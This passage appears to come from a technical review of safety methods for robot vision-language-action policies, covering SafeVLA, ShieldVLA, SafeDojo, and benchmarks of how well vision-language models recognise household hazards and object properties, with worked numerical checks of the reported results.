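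These changes test whether the policy recognises familiar things that look different, such as a handsaw with a new texture, but not whether it avoids a type of hazard that was missing from its training. A closer test of the latter used five new rules that GPT-4 helped to identify, including one on improper contact with electrical appliances. The average cost under that rule was 0.015 for SafeVLA and 0.351 for FLaRe. But 99.5% of these violations also broke one of the original five rules, so SafeVLA had already been trained to avoid nearly all of them.

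The results in new types of buildings are more persuasive. On DivScene, a dataset with 81 types of scenes such as shops and hospitals, SafeVLA had an average cost of 1.0 and a success rate of 39%, compared with 10.5 and 37% for FLaRe. But a policy could achieve these results by avoiding collisions in general, without recognising any hazards.

### Leaving the simulator

Zhang and colleagues also demonstrate their approach on physical robot arms, which differ from the one in the simulator. The system locates objects using FoundationPose, a model that estimates an object's position and orientation. The demonstration suggests that the approach can carry over to other hardware, but the researchers report no success rate or safety cost for the demonstration and say that extensive testing on physical robots is a necessary next step.

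FoundationPose can locate a canister but does not determine whether it is dangerous, so that tag would have to come from somewhere else. The trained policy can act without explicit tags because it has already learned what to avoid. But measuring its safety in a real kitchen, or training it further there, requires calculating the cost without the simulator's records. That takes a detector to name each object, a sensor to register contact, and some way to notice that an object has moved or broken. The "critical point" rule is even harder to apply, because a person cannot push everything in a kitchen to see what falls and then undo the damage.

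Learning the tags during training also makes them difficult to change. A user who inherits a vase could add it to a sentence for the filter of Tabbara and colleagues, but with SafeVLA someone would have to build scenes with such a vase and train the policy again. SafeVLA also doesn't check the policy's actions once it is running. Hu and colleagues criticise this, arguing that training alone makes safety a soft objective and leaves the robot's behaviour dependent on a probabilistic model. A robot could combine SafeVLA with Hu and colleagues' filter, so that the policy seldom approaches a hazard and the filter steps in when it does.

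Other researchers have tried to define costs without the simulator's predefined rules. *SafeDojo* trains a VLA policy with costs that a video model predicts from the robot's planned actions, so the robot has less need to try unsafe actions during training. Tayal and Nambi replace the simulator's labels with scores from a VLM, which can judge a scene from images alone.

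## ShieldVLA: a vision-language model as the source of training costs

SafeVLA calculates costs from simulator records, which a real kitchen doesn't have, so Tayal and Nambi derive them from the robot's camera images. In their September 2026 system, ShieldVLA, the open VLM Qwen3-VL-8B rates these images for several kinds of danger, and software turns the ratings into a training signal. The simulator adds one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. The trained policy runs without the VLM or a safety filter.

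### From five ratings to one margin

For household scenes, the prompt contains five questions based on SafeVLA's five rules. Qwen answers each with a number from 0 to 1, and the prompt describes what some of the numbers mean.

| Question | Weight | Example of a lower rating | Meaning of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 0.3: close to a wall but able to move | Stuck and colliding repeatedly |
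| Dangerous equipment | 5 | 0.3: close to a dangerous object, no contact | Touching a highly dangerous object |
| Blind spot | 2 | 0.5: the object may be partly hidden | The object has left the camera's view |
| Fragile | 4 | 0.3: close to fragile items, none disturbed | Several items knocked over or broken |
| Critical point | 5 | 0.3: precarious object nearby, undisturbed | An object has fallen or is about to |

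A simpler prompt would ask the model to rate the safety of the whole image from 1 to 10. Tayal and Nambi argue that such a number mixes unrelated factors and that its scale drifts between scenes, while written descriptions keep the scale steady. Using separate questions also lets a designer rewrite one that produces bad ratings without changing the others.

The software multiplies each rating s by its weight w and adds up the results to get the severity of the frame:

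ρ = Σ w × s

Severity ranges from 0 to 19. The researchers set the weights by hand, so their choices also determine how hazards compare. For example, a robot stuck in a corner after hitting something out of view scores 3 + 2 = 5, the same as one touching a highly dangerous object.

A severity of 5 does not yet show whether a frame is safe. To find a cutoff, the software fits a logistic curve to the severities and the episode labels:

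P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aρ + b))

The fit determines the numbers a and b, and the safety margin is

ℓ = −(aρ + b)

The margin is positive when the estimated probability of "unsafe" is below one half and negative when it is above. The following example uses invented values of a = 0.5 and b = −2, which put the cutoff at ρ = 4.

| Frame | Ratings above 0 | ρ | ℓ | P(unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty hallway | None | 0 | 2.00 | 0.12 |
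| Arm beside a wine glass | Corner 0.3, fragile 0.3, critical point 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Glass tipped over | Corner 0.3, fragile 0.6, critical point 1.0 | 8.3 | −2.15 | 0.90 |

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a small set of labels is enough to fit it. But the labels are crude, because each one covers a whole episode. If the robot drives safely for 40 frames and knocks over a vase in the next, all 41 frames count as unsafe. The fitted curve therefore estimates whether a frame comes from an unsafe episode rather than whether the frame itself shows danger.

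The household prompt has two problems of its own. First, it opens by stating that the simulator has detected a collision or violation, although the system is supposed to score every frame, including the empty hallway. This could inflate the ratings. The fit can correct a uniform increase through b, but it cannot correct a rating for a hazard that isn't there. Second, the blind-spot question is about an object that the robot saw earlier, which a single image cannot show.

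### The score belongs to the frame

ShieldVLA's VLM rates whole frames, whereas IMPACT gives the wine glass its own score, which a planner can look up. Qwen's ratings for the second frame in the example add up to 3.6, but that total doesn't identify the glass. The policy has to learn to connect severity with breakable objects from many frames in which the severity rises as the arm approaches one. Qwen also gives a one-sentence reason for its ratings, which helps an engineer find mistakes, but the training does not use it.

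A frame score has some advantages over an object tag. It can reflect how objects are arranged, for example that a vase stands half over the edge of a shelf, without a separate calculation for each pair of objects. It also distinguishes a near miss from a breakage, whereas SafeVLA adds 1 for any violation.

However, a frame score cannot exempt the object the robot is supposed to move, because Qwen's prompt does not include the robot's instruction. If the task is to fetch a vase, Qwen may score a correct grasp at 0.6, the prompt's value for a displaced fragile item. That adds 2.4 to the severity and, with the invented values above, takes 1.2 off the margin. Training could then discourage the grasp that the task requires.

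None of the five questions covers value either. Even with a sixth question about value, Qwen could not tell the flatmate's inherited mug from the identical bought one.

### Switching between reward and recovery

The margin describes only the present frame. To look ahead, ShieldVLA trains a second neural network, the safety critic, which estimates the worst margin that will follow from an action. It uses the same reachability idea as the language-conditioned filter of Tabbara and colleagues. For an image o and an action a, the critic learns

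Q(o, a) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(o) + γ × min{ ℓ(o), Q of the best next action }

where γ is 0.99 for household tasks. Suppose the arm is beside the wine glass, with a margin of 0.20. One action swings the arm into the glass, and the best value available afterwards is −2.15. Its Q is 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × (−2.15), or about −2.13. Another action backs away to a position with a value of 1.5. The smaller of 0.20 and 1.5 is 0.20, so the Q of that action is 0.20. The critic can tell the two actions apart although the image is the same.

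Training then uses Q to choose between two objectives. If the policy's intended action has a Q above a small threshold (0.05 for household tasks), the software updates the policy for task reward alone. Otherwise, it ignores the reward and updates the policy to choose an action with a higher Q. SafeVLA's Lagrangian method, by contrast, trades reward against cost in every state, including an empty hallway.

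ShieldVLA still has an adjustable weight, β, which sets how strongly the recovery updates change the policy. β adjusts to the average episode cost as SafeVLA's multiplier does, but it never goes below 0.5, so the robot keeps learning recovery after it has met the cost limit. The cost limits for the two household tasks, 2.32 and 8.67, match SafeVLA's, which suggests that training also uses the simulator's own cost count and therefore relies on more than one label per episode.

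It is also unclear how the VLM scores frames fast enough for training. In the published algorithm, the VLM scores the new frames that the policy encounters in each round of training. But Qwen took about 26 minutes on eight GPUs to score 25,600 frames from a small wheeled robot. At that rate, scoring the same robot's 12 million training steps would take about 200 hours, yet the whole training run took about 8 hours. Tayal and Nambi also write that the scoring takes place before training or during data collection. Scoring before training would miss the new frames, and scoring all of them during collection would still take about 200 hours.

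The critic only approximates the worst future margin, and the margins it learns from are also estimates. Tayal and Nambi therefore describe their safety results as empirical and offer no guarantee.

### Results in five simulated environments

Three of the five test environments contain only plain obstacles. In Dubins-VL, a simple car steers around circles seen from above. In TurtleBot-Nav, a wheeled robot drives past a cylinder to a coloured ball. In Franka-Reach, an arm reaches past a cylinder. The other two are navigation and fetching tasks from Safety-CHORES, the household benchmark built for SafeVLA.

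Each cell gives the success rate and then the average cumulative cost over 200 episodes. The last column is calculated from the published costs.

| Environment | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA | Cost reduction from SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 8% / 45.7 | 22% / 2.66 | 32% / 1.30 | 51% |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 30% / 22.2 | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.90 | 53% |
| Safety-CHORES, navigation | 45% / 13.2 | 59% / 1.82 | 68% / 1.44 | 21% |
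| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 15% / 14.1 | 34% / 8.98 | 49% / 5.50 | 39% |
| Franka-Reach | 10% / 45.0 | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.50 | 74% |

ShieldVLA had a higher success rate and a lower cost than SafeVLA in every environment. In Tayal and Nambi's table, the five cost reductions average about 47% and the sum of the five costs falls by 55%, so the table does not support the 57% average reduction they report. The table does match their reported average gain of 13 percentage points in success rate.

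Costs fell less where object tags matter. The average reduction was 30% in the two household tasks, the only ones that contain fragile or dangerous objects. The largest reduction was in a task where an arm avoids a single cylinder, which doesn't require identifying the cylinder.

An episode counts as a success here only if the robot completes the task without any violations. SafeVLA's paper doesn't have this condition, which is probably why it reports success rates of 86.5% for navigation and 63.7% for fetching, compared with 59% and 34% here. The costs are much closer, and the fetching cost of 8.98 matches the higher of the two conflicting figures in SafeVLA's paper.

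ShieldVLA's success rate was fairly stable across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 3 to 5 percentage points in each environment. SafeVLA's figures have no such estimate, so the 9-point lead in household navigation is less certain than the 20-point lead in TurtleBot-Nav. The Dubins-VL results are inconsistent. ShieldVLA's cost there is zero in the text but 1.30 in the main table. A separate test of the switching threshold reports 46% success at a cost of 0.82, both better than the main result.

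Changes in colour and lighting raised SafeVLA's costs in most of the tests, but ShieldVLA's cost in household navigation fell from 1.44 to 0.77 when both changed. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the critic rates unfamiliar images as riskier and switches to recovery earlier. That cannot be the direct cause, because the critic and the switch operate only during training. In the fetching task, ShieldVLA's cost rose from 5.50 to 7.18, still well below SafeVLA's 12.66.

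### What the VLM adds to a collision signal

ShieldVLA differs from SafeVLA in both its costs and its training method, so the main results do not show how much the VLM contributes. To measure this, Tayal and Nambi kept the critic and the switch but replaced Qwen's margins with a plain collision signal of +1 for a frame without a collision and −5 for a frame with one. They ran this version in four of the environments.

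| Environment | SafeVLA | Switch with collision signal | Switch with VLM scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | 34% / 14.6 | 31% / 2.80 | 54% / 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES, navigation | 59% / 1.82 | 65% / 1.60 | 68% / 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 34% / 8.98 | 60% / 7.14 | 49% / 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach | 34% / 13.4 | 25% / 1.20 | 45% / 3.50 |

The VLM scores gave a higher success rate than the collision signal in three of the four environments, though by only 3 points in household navigation. The collision signal gave a higher success rate in fetching and a lower cost in TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach. Tayal and Nambi write that the collision signal makes task performance collapse in three environments, but the success rates support this in only two of them.

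In the household tasks, much of the improvement over SafeVLA came from the new training method. Replacing SafeVLA's method with the switch and a collision signal cut the cost of fetching by 1.84, and adding the VLM scores cut it by another 1.64. For navigation, the two reductions were 0.22 and 0.16. The success rate in fetching rose from 34% to 60% with the collision signal, then fell to 49% when the VLM scores were added. One possible reason for the fall is that the target object is not exempt, even though the robot has to disturb it to fetch it, but the experiment does not test this.

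The comparison is somewhat unfair to the VLM, because the collision signal requires a correct label for every frame, which a simulator provides automatically. In a real kitchen, a VLM that nearly matched the collision signal's performance using images and one label per episode would still be useful.

Another test in TurtleBot-Nav kept the VLM scores and the critic but replaced the switch with a SafeVLA-style penalty. Success fell from 54% to 33%, while the cost rose only from 6.90 to 7.80, so most of the reduction from SafeVLA's 14.6 remained. In that environment, at least, the switch mainly helped the robot finish the task.

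### How well Qwen separates safe frames from unsafe ones

The appendix reports the scorer's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe frame gets a higher severity than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.548 on 9,344 frames of household navigation.

The AUROC of 0.548 is close to chance, but it provides little evidence about how often Qwen is right, because the labels would limit even a perfect scorer's AUROC. Suppose a fifth of the frames in unsafe episodes show real danger and the rest look just like frames from safe episodes. A perfect scorer would rank the dangerous fifth correctly and could only guess about the others, so its AUROC would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. Qwen's severities also had a weak correlation of 0.27 with the total cost of an episode.

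Tayal and Nambi do not report accuracy for each household question, so it is unknown whether Qwen rates a wine glass as more fragile than a soft toy or recognises a handsaw as dangerous. A test could compare its answers with the simulator's object records, which hold the correct ones.

TurtleBot-Nav allows a stricter test because the simulator records the true distance to the obstacle. The researchers used 160 selected robot positions to measure how well the scores separated safe from unsafe frames before contact.

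| Scorer | Five questions | Seven questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.512 | 0.608 |

With the original five questions, neither model did noticeably better than guessing. The smaller one gave every question the same rating on a given frame, a failure called mode collapse. The five ratings then carry no more information than one, and the weights only scale it. Tayal and Nambi conclude that scorers below 8 billion parameters are too small, although they tested none between 2 and 8 billion.

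The two added questions came from a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It received pairs of frames that the scorer had ranked in the wrong order and proposed questions that would have separated them. For the wheeled robot, it suggested asking how close the obstacle's edge is and how much the obstacle overlaps the robot's footprint in the image. For household scenes, its two most popular suggestions were to ask whether something blocks the way ahead and how close the nearest obstacle is. Neither of these concerns fragile or dangerous objects. Similarly, most of SafeVLA's improvement came from corners and blind spots.

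The 8B model was the better scorer, but training with its scores instead of the 2B model's made surprisingly little difference to the robot. The wheeled robot succeeded in 56% of episodes with a cost of 7.59 when trained with the 2B model's scores, and in 54% with a cost of 6.90 when trained with the 8B model's. The 2B model may still recognise an obstacle that fills the frame, a case that the pre-contact test leaves out. Even so, a policy's good results are weak evidence that the VLM used to train it judged the scenes well.

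### Lower cost without early warning

One reason to use a VLM is that an image may show danger before anything collides. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested this on simulated driving in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. They used CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches a sentence, to compare each image with four desirable descriptions and four undesirable ones, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". Matches with the desirable descriptions added a bonus to the reward. They also used the average match with the undesirable ones when updating the Lagrangian multiplier, but left the simulator's collision cost unchanged.

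The table gives the percentage of episodes whose cost exceeded 100, which is four times the limit. The first three rows come from one driving simulator, where the harder settings have denser traffic and larger maps.

| Setting | Without CLIP | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet Car-Reach | 13.2% | 12.7% |

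CLIP clearly helped only in the Hard setting, where the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. Part of that reduction may come from cars doing less, since 28.6% of Hard episodes with CLIP had no cost but also very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

Tetteh and Fleming tested on a simulated racetrack whether CLIP's scores give early warning of a contact. They compared the scores in the 40 steps before a contact, about 1.6 seconds, with the scores at other times. No score rose before contact, and the score for undesirable descriptions barely changed, averaging 0.626 with a standard deviation of 0.0065. They did not run this test on MetaDrive, so the scores might still give early warning there.

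The multiplier could not have reflected a warning anyway, because the software averages the undesirable score over whole episodes, which discards its timing. Replaying the training records without that score changed the multiplier by less than 0.0004. On the racetrack, the average cost of six methods also had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance their cars travelled, so a low cost mostly meant that a car had hardly moved. No car completed even the first stage of the route.

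ShieldVLA avoids the averaging problem because its critic receives a separate margin for every frame. Its success rate rose along with its safety, so inactivity alone cannot explain its results. Inactivity could, however, explain the collision signal's very low costs in TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach, where success was also low.

But ShieldVLA's lower costs do not show that Qwen's danger ratings rise before contact. Even if they rose only at the moment of contact, the critic would learn to assign a low Q to the actions that lead to it, as it does with the collision signal. The best direct evidence of early warning is the AUROC of 0.608 before contact, from 160 positions of a robot facing a single cylinder.

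### Predicting contact from planned actions

*SafeDojo* trains a policy inside a video model and uses a cost that gives early warning of contact. A small network takes the video model's internal state and the robot's next eight planned steps and predicts the probability of touching the obstacle at each step. The cost of an imagined trajectory is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, and a Lagrangian method keeps the average cost near or below 0.2.

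The network learned from 1,500 simulated trajectories for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions. Its AUROC on new data was between 0.91 and 0.97, far above Qwen's, but its task is easier because it trained on labelled contacts in the same simulated scenes.

On the SafeLIBERO benchmark, the policy completed the task without a collision in 53.25% of episodes with an obstacle near the target, compared with 45.00% for a version of SafeVLA trained from the same starting policy. With the obstacle in the arm's path, which training didn't include, the rates were 49.62% and 49.50%, which seems to be a difference of one episode in 800. The advantage was larger on real arms, where the policy succeeded without a collision in 35 of 50 trials, compared with 18. These trials used a box as the obstacle, and the team collected no collisions on the real robots for training.

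These predicted costs contain no object tags. The labels record only whether the robot touched the obstacle, and the researchers acknowledge that this leaves out contact force. A predicted collision with a cardboard box therefore costs as much as one with a wine glass. Object-specific costs would require a separate probability for each object, which the software could multiply by a weight:

c = Σ p(o) × w(o)

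Here p(o) is the predicted probability of touching object o, and w(o) is its contact cost. A VLM could set w(o) once per scene while the network predicts p(o) at every step. Neither ShieldVLA nor SafeDojo does this. The result would depend on how accurately the VLM tags each object.

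## How reliable the tags are in real clutter

A tag can go wrong at five points between the camera and the contact cost. The detector may miss the object, or its mask may include part of a neighbouring one. The software may attach the score to the wrong object. The property that matters, such as whether a mug is full, may not be visible in the image. Finally, the model may give a different score when it sees the same scene again. Clutter makes most of these errors more likely because objects hide, touch and resemble one another.

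### From a missed object to an unstable score

If the software builds its cost map only from detected objects, a missed wine glass won't be on the map, and the planner may send the arm straight into the glass. The same happens when a VLM lists the objects for the detector to find and leaves one out. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on videos of household robots doing something unsafe and sorted the failures by cause. For hazards that were easy to see or followed from an object's physical properties, one Qwen3 model's rate of overlooked objects was 64.8%.

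A hidden object is hard to locate even when its presence is known. In *CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026), a simulated arm pushed a cutting board until it could grasp the handle, while FoundationPose tracked the board. The tracker was accurate to within 5 millimetres in 88.2% of frames, but its average error was 13.2 millimetres. If that average gives every frame equal weight, the error in the remaining frames must have averaged at least 7 centimetres. The large errors came mainly from short tracking failures during contact, when the gripper can block the camera's view. An error that large can place one object's safety cost where its neighbour is.

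Transparent objects cause a similar error because depth sensors can overestimate their distance. Suppose a glass stands 0.9 metres from the camera and 100 pixels to the right of the image centre, but the sensor measures the wall behind it, 1.2 metres away. With a focal length of 600 pixels, the software places the glass 0.3 metres too far back and 0.20 metres to the right instead of 0.15. Even if the VLM scores the glass correctly, the cost map stores its cost at the wall.

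When segmentation merges two objects into one mask, both get the same score. If a vase gets the score of the toy bear in front of it, the planner can push the vase as freely as the bear. If the bear gets the vase's score, the robot only takes a detour. Measurements of how often masks merge in household clutter are hard to find.

Even with good masks, a score can be assigned to the wrong object. IMPACT numbers the objects in the image, and if GPT-4o mixes up the numbers for the wine glass and the bear, their scores are swapped. A swap is harder to notice than a missing score because the list still contains one high score and one low one.

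Some properties are not visible in the image. An opaque mug can look the same full or empty, a crack may face away from the camera, and acrylic can look exactly like glass. A better model cannot determine these properties from the same image. If three in ten of the opaque mugs on a counter hold hot coffee and nothing in the image distinguishes them, the best estimate for any one mug is a 30% chance that it holds coffee.

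A model's accuracy can also change with the number of images it receives or the format of the prompt, even when the scene stays the same. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) had three open VLMs rate frames from robot recordings as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, given the current frame and some earlier ones. InternVL rated 63.5% of the frames correctly when it received up to 16 images and 48.9% when it received up to 18, while Qwen's accuracy stayed between 71.7% and 73.4% for every number of images tested. In tests by Sosa Guzmán and colleagues, switching the prompt format to function calls made Gemini ER 2 miss about three times as many hazards.

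### How the errors multiply

Suppose the software finds and outlines an object correctly 95% of the time, attaches the score to the right object 95% of the time, and gets a correct score from the model 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that one object has the right tag is

0.95³ ≈ 0.86

and the chance that ten objects on a counter all have the right tag is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

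To get all ten right in nine scenes out of ten, each step would have to succeed about 99.65% of the time.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Poor light or a tall cereal box blocking the view can cause several wrong tags at once. Because the average is still 1.4 wrong tags per ten objects, this clustering leaves more scenes with no errors. In the extreme case, where the tags in a scene are either all right or all wrong, 86% of scenes would be entirely right.

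Many wrong tags do no harm. If the robot's path passes only three of the ten objects, only those three tags matter, and all three are right 63% of the time if errors are independent. A wrong tag on one of those objects does harm only if it changes what the planner does, as a 5 instead of a 6 does in IMPACT.

### Tests of object properties

Few tests measure how accurately models judge object properties in crowded scenes. Gao and colleagues test fragility on images cropped to a single object, so the model never has to find the object or tell it apart from its neighbours.

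One part of ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark, comes closer. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) pairs 164 generated images with physical limits for an imaginary robot, such as a payload of 10 kilograms per arm. The model has to point to the objects the robot can safely handle, so it must judge weight, shape and other properties by sight.

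Models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They had the most trouble with limits that depend on the gripper's shape and type. In one example, the robot had a simple clamp and could not hold any object whose weight would make the object rotate out of it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose an unsafe place to grasp the object.

A single wrong point counts as a violation, so these figures are not error rates per object. A model that points to six objects and judges each correctly 90% of the time would break the limit in 47% of images. The correct answers are human judgements. Jindal and colleagues kept only images for which at least 80% of raters agreed that a forbidden object was present, but nobody could weigh the objects because the images came from an image generator.

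ASIMOV-2.0 also tests hazard recognition. The same three models correctly identified the likely type of injury in an average of 92.3% of 319 written scenes based on hospital injury reports. The paper reports that accuracy was lower on generated videos than on text, by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1. This suggests that the models have information about hazards that they don't always apply to video.

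Google DeepMind has also tested its own robotics models this way. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER, a VLM with extra training for robots, performed about as well as the general model Gemini 2.0 Flash on the first ASIMOV datasets. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the next version recognised risks better than its predecessor on ASIMOV-2.0, and further training in reasoning about safety produced state-of-the-art results on the pointing task. Google DeepMind has since announced Gemini Robotics 2, on July 30, 2026, according to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots.

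Simulators allow a stricter check of mass and friction estimates because they store the true values. Cicek and colleagues drew the cutting board's mass at random between 0.4 and 0.8 kilograms and had a VLM estimate it. Over 100 samples, the average error was 0.29 kilograms, while always guessing 0.6 kilograms would give an average error of 0.10. For friction, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, the average error was 0.14, compared with about 0.08 for a constant guess. The comparison is hard on the VLM, which did not know the ranges, and a board's appearance may give little clue to a randomly chosen mass. But a household robot has the same problem with an opaque bottle that could be full or empty.

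### Tests of hazard recognition

Larger recent tests measure whether a model detects dangerous situations. This skill is related to tagging, because a VLM that misses a glass on the edge of a fridge cannot tag it. But a model can detect a dangerous scene without being able to score each object in it.

*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) placed VLMs in simulated homes, where they could walk, turn, look up and down, and report hazards within 20 steps. The 1,000 tasks contain 3,000 hazards of five types, such as paper beside a lit stove or a knife within a child's reach. To build the scenes, human annotators labelled 367 objects with properties such as "flammable", but the benchmark scores only the hazards a model reports.

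The table gives precision, recall and F1 as percentages. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. The last column gives recall for objects at risk of falling, the hazards a careless push would most easily trigger.

| Inspector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Falling objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 41.4 | 29.9 | 34.7 | 11.3 |
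| GPT-5.5 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 30.8 | 14.5 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 58.9 | 17.8 | 27.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 47.2 | 11.6 | 18.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, further trained | 58.3 | 37.1 | 45.3 | 14.9 |

The human result comes from one person on 50 of the tasks, but such a small sample cannot explain a gap this large. Yao and colleagues conclude that models flag the obvious hazards and overlook most of the others. GPT-5.5 does not quite fit their description, because it also raised false alarms, which made up about seven in ten of its reports. After further training, a small model outperformed the commercial ones but still found only about one in seven of the objects at risk of falling.

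The hazards in this test are also clearer than many in a real home. Before building the tasks, the team used GPT-5.5 to check every candidate hazard from ten angles, and discarded the four out of five that the model judged unclear or unconvincing.

Pu and colleagues' benchmark has almost the same name but tests the timing of warnings. It contains 438 simulated and generated videos in which a household robot does something unsafe. The best moment for a warning is after the robot has visibly started the dangerous movement but while there is still time to stop it.

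| Model | Videos flagged | Warned too early | Warned at the best time | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97.0% | 53.9% | 22.2% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.6% | 66.9% | 14.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.1% | 37.9% | 13.9% | 29.2% |

(The remaining warnings came late. "Missed" seems to include warnings after the accident, since some rows add up to more than 100% with the share flagged.)

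Every video contains a hazard, so a model that raised the alarm at the first frame every time would flag them all. The high detection rates are therefore weak evidence of good judgement. A robot that regularly warned too early would often stop or detour around harmless things.

Pu and colleagues also built HD-Guard, a system in which a fast model checks the video and passes doubtful moments to a larger one. It reduced early warnings to 24.9% but missed 32.2% of the hazards. Its average delay was 3.1 seconds, during which an arm moving at 20 centimetres per second would travel 62 centimetres. A system this slow could tag the objects before the arm moves but could not stop an imminent collision.

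### Images compared with written descriptions

A VLM may misjudge a scene because it fails to recognize what is there or because it fails to identify the danger. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes using 1,207 generated images of laboratories, 37.4% of them hazardous. Each image has a scene graph, a structured list of the objects, their states and the relations between them. The team tested how well seven VLMs judged whether each scene was hazardous. The table gives F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1, for five of them.

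| Model | Image only | Model describes the image first | Correct description only | Image and correct description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

All seven models scored higher with a correct description than with the image, and all scored lower with both than with the description alone. The models could mostly judge what makes a laboratory dangerous but had trouble identifying the objects and their relations in the image. Writing their own description first helped three of the five models in the table and made no real difference for the two Gemini models.

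The comparison somewhat favours text because GPT-5 derived both the descriptions and the correct answers from the same written scenarios, while the image generator then had to draw everything in the descriptions. Gemini 3 Pro filtered out images that didn't match their descriptions well enough, so the images may also favour the Gemini models.

In one version of the test, the descriptions also listed object properties such as "breakable" or "flammable". This lowered F1 for five of the seven models, including Mistral Medium 3, which fell from 0.92 to 0.81. A model that reads "breakable" may treat a beaker standing safely on a bench as a hazard. The text supplied the properties, so the test does not measure whether a VLM can recognise them in an image.

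Chakraborty and colleagues also trained three small models to describe the scene before judging it. On 21 real photographs, 13 of them hazardous, each model recognised one hazardous scene before the training and between four and seven afterwards. The training evidently carries over to real images, but the best model still missed six of the 13 hazardous scenes.

### Accuracy on real robot recordings

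Unlike most of these tests, the study by Farooq and colleagues uses recordings from real robots. Its 34,912 frames cover indoor and outdoor navigation. A frame is labeled unsafe if the robot touches something or comes very close to it, whether it is a cushion or a glass door. The study therefore tests hazard recognition and does not measure any property of the objects.

Qwen had the highest accuracy, at 73.4%. However, 71.6% of the frames are safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would do almost as well. No model recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames in any configuration, or about 15 out of 1,419. The models may have labelled some of the other unsafe frames "potentially unsafe", which would still prompt a robot to slow down.

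All three models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Tayal and Nambi also found that small scorers were poor at telling safe frames from unsafe ones.

### When to avoid an object

A robot that cannot be sure of a tag can still act sensibly if it knows how uncertain the tag is. Suppose a detour costs 2 and breaking an object costs 50, in the same units. Let p be the chance that the object is fragile, and assume that contact would break it if it is. The expected cost of brushing past is 50p, so the robot should take the detour when

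50p > 2, or p > 2/50 = 0.04

In general, the robot should avoid an object when the chance that it is fragile exceeds the detour cost divided by the damage cost. If the detour cost is less than 5% of the damage cost, the robot should avoid even an object that is 95% likely to be sturdy.

To apply this rule to an object that a VLM scores 3 out of 10, the robot needs to know what fraction of objects with that score are fragile, because it can't compare the 3 itself with 0.04. If 1% are fragile, the robot should push the object, but if 10% are, it should go around.

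The robot needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 4% of the objects assigned a 0.04 chance of being fragile turn out to be fragile. If the model assigns 0.02 when the true chance is 0.10, the robot brushes past at an expected cost of 5 instead of taking a detour at a cost of 2, which adds 3 to its expected cost. If the model assigns 0.10 when the true chance is 0.02, the robot takes the detour at a cost of 2 to avoid an expected cost of 1, so overstating fragility adds only 1 and is the smaller mistake in this example.

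Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes many examples. Concluding with 95% confidence that fewer than 4% of the objects a model calls sturdy are fragile would require testing a random sample of 74 of them and finding none fragile. The human-labelled fragility test in PhysObjects probably has only 37 pairs.

Farooq and colleagues measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

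ECE = Σ (n / N) × | accuracy − confidence |

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 80 answers with 90% confidence and gets 72 (90%) right, a gap of 0. It gives another 20 with 70% confidence and gets 10 (50%) right, a gap of 0.2. The ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

The model has to assign fragile objects a higher probability of being fragile than sturdy ones, and a low expected calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee this when fragile objects are rare. If 4% of objects are fragile and a model calls every object sturdy with 96% confidence, its ECE is 0, but it cannot tell which objects are fragile.

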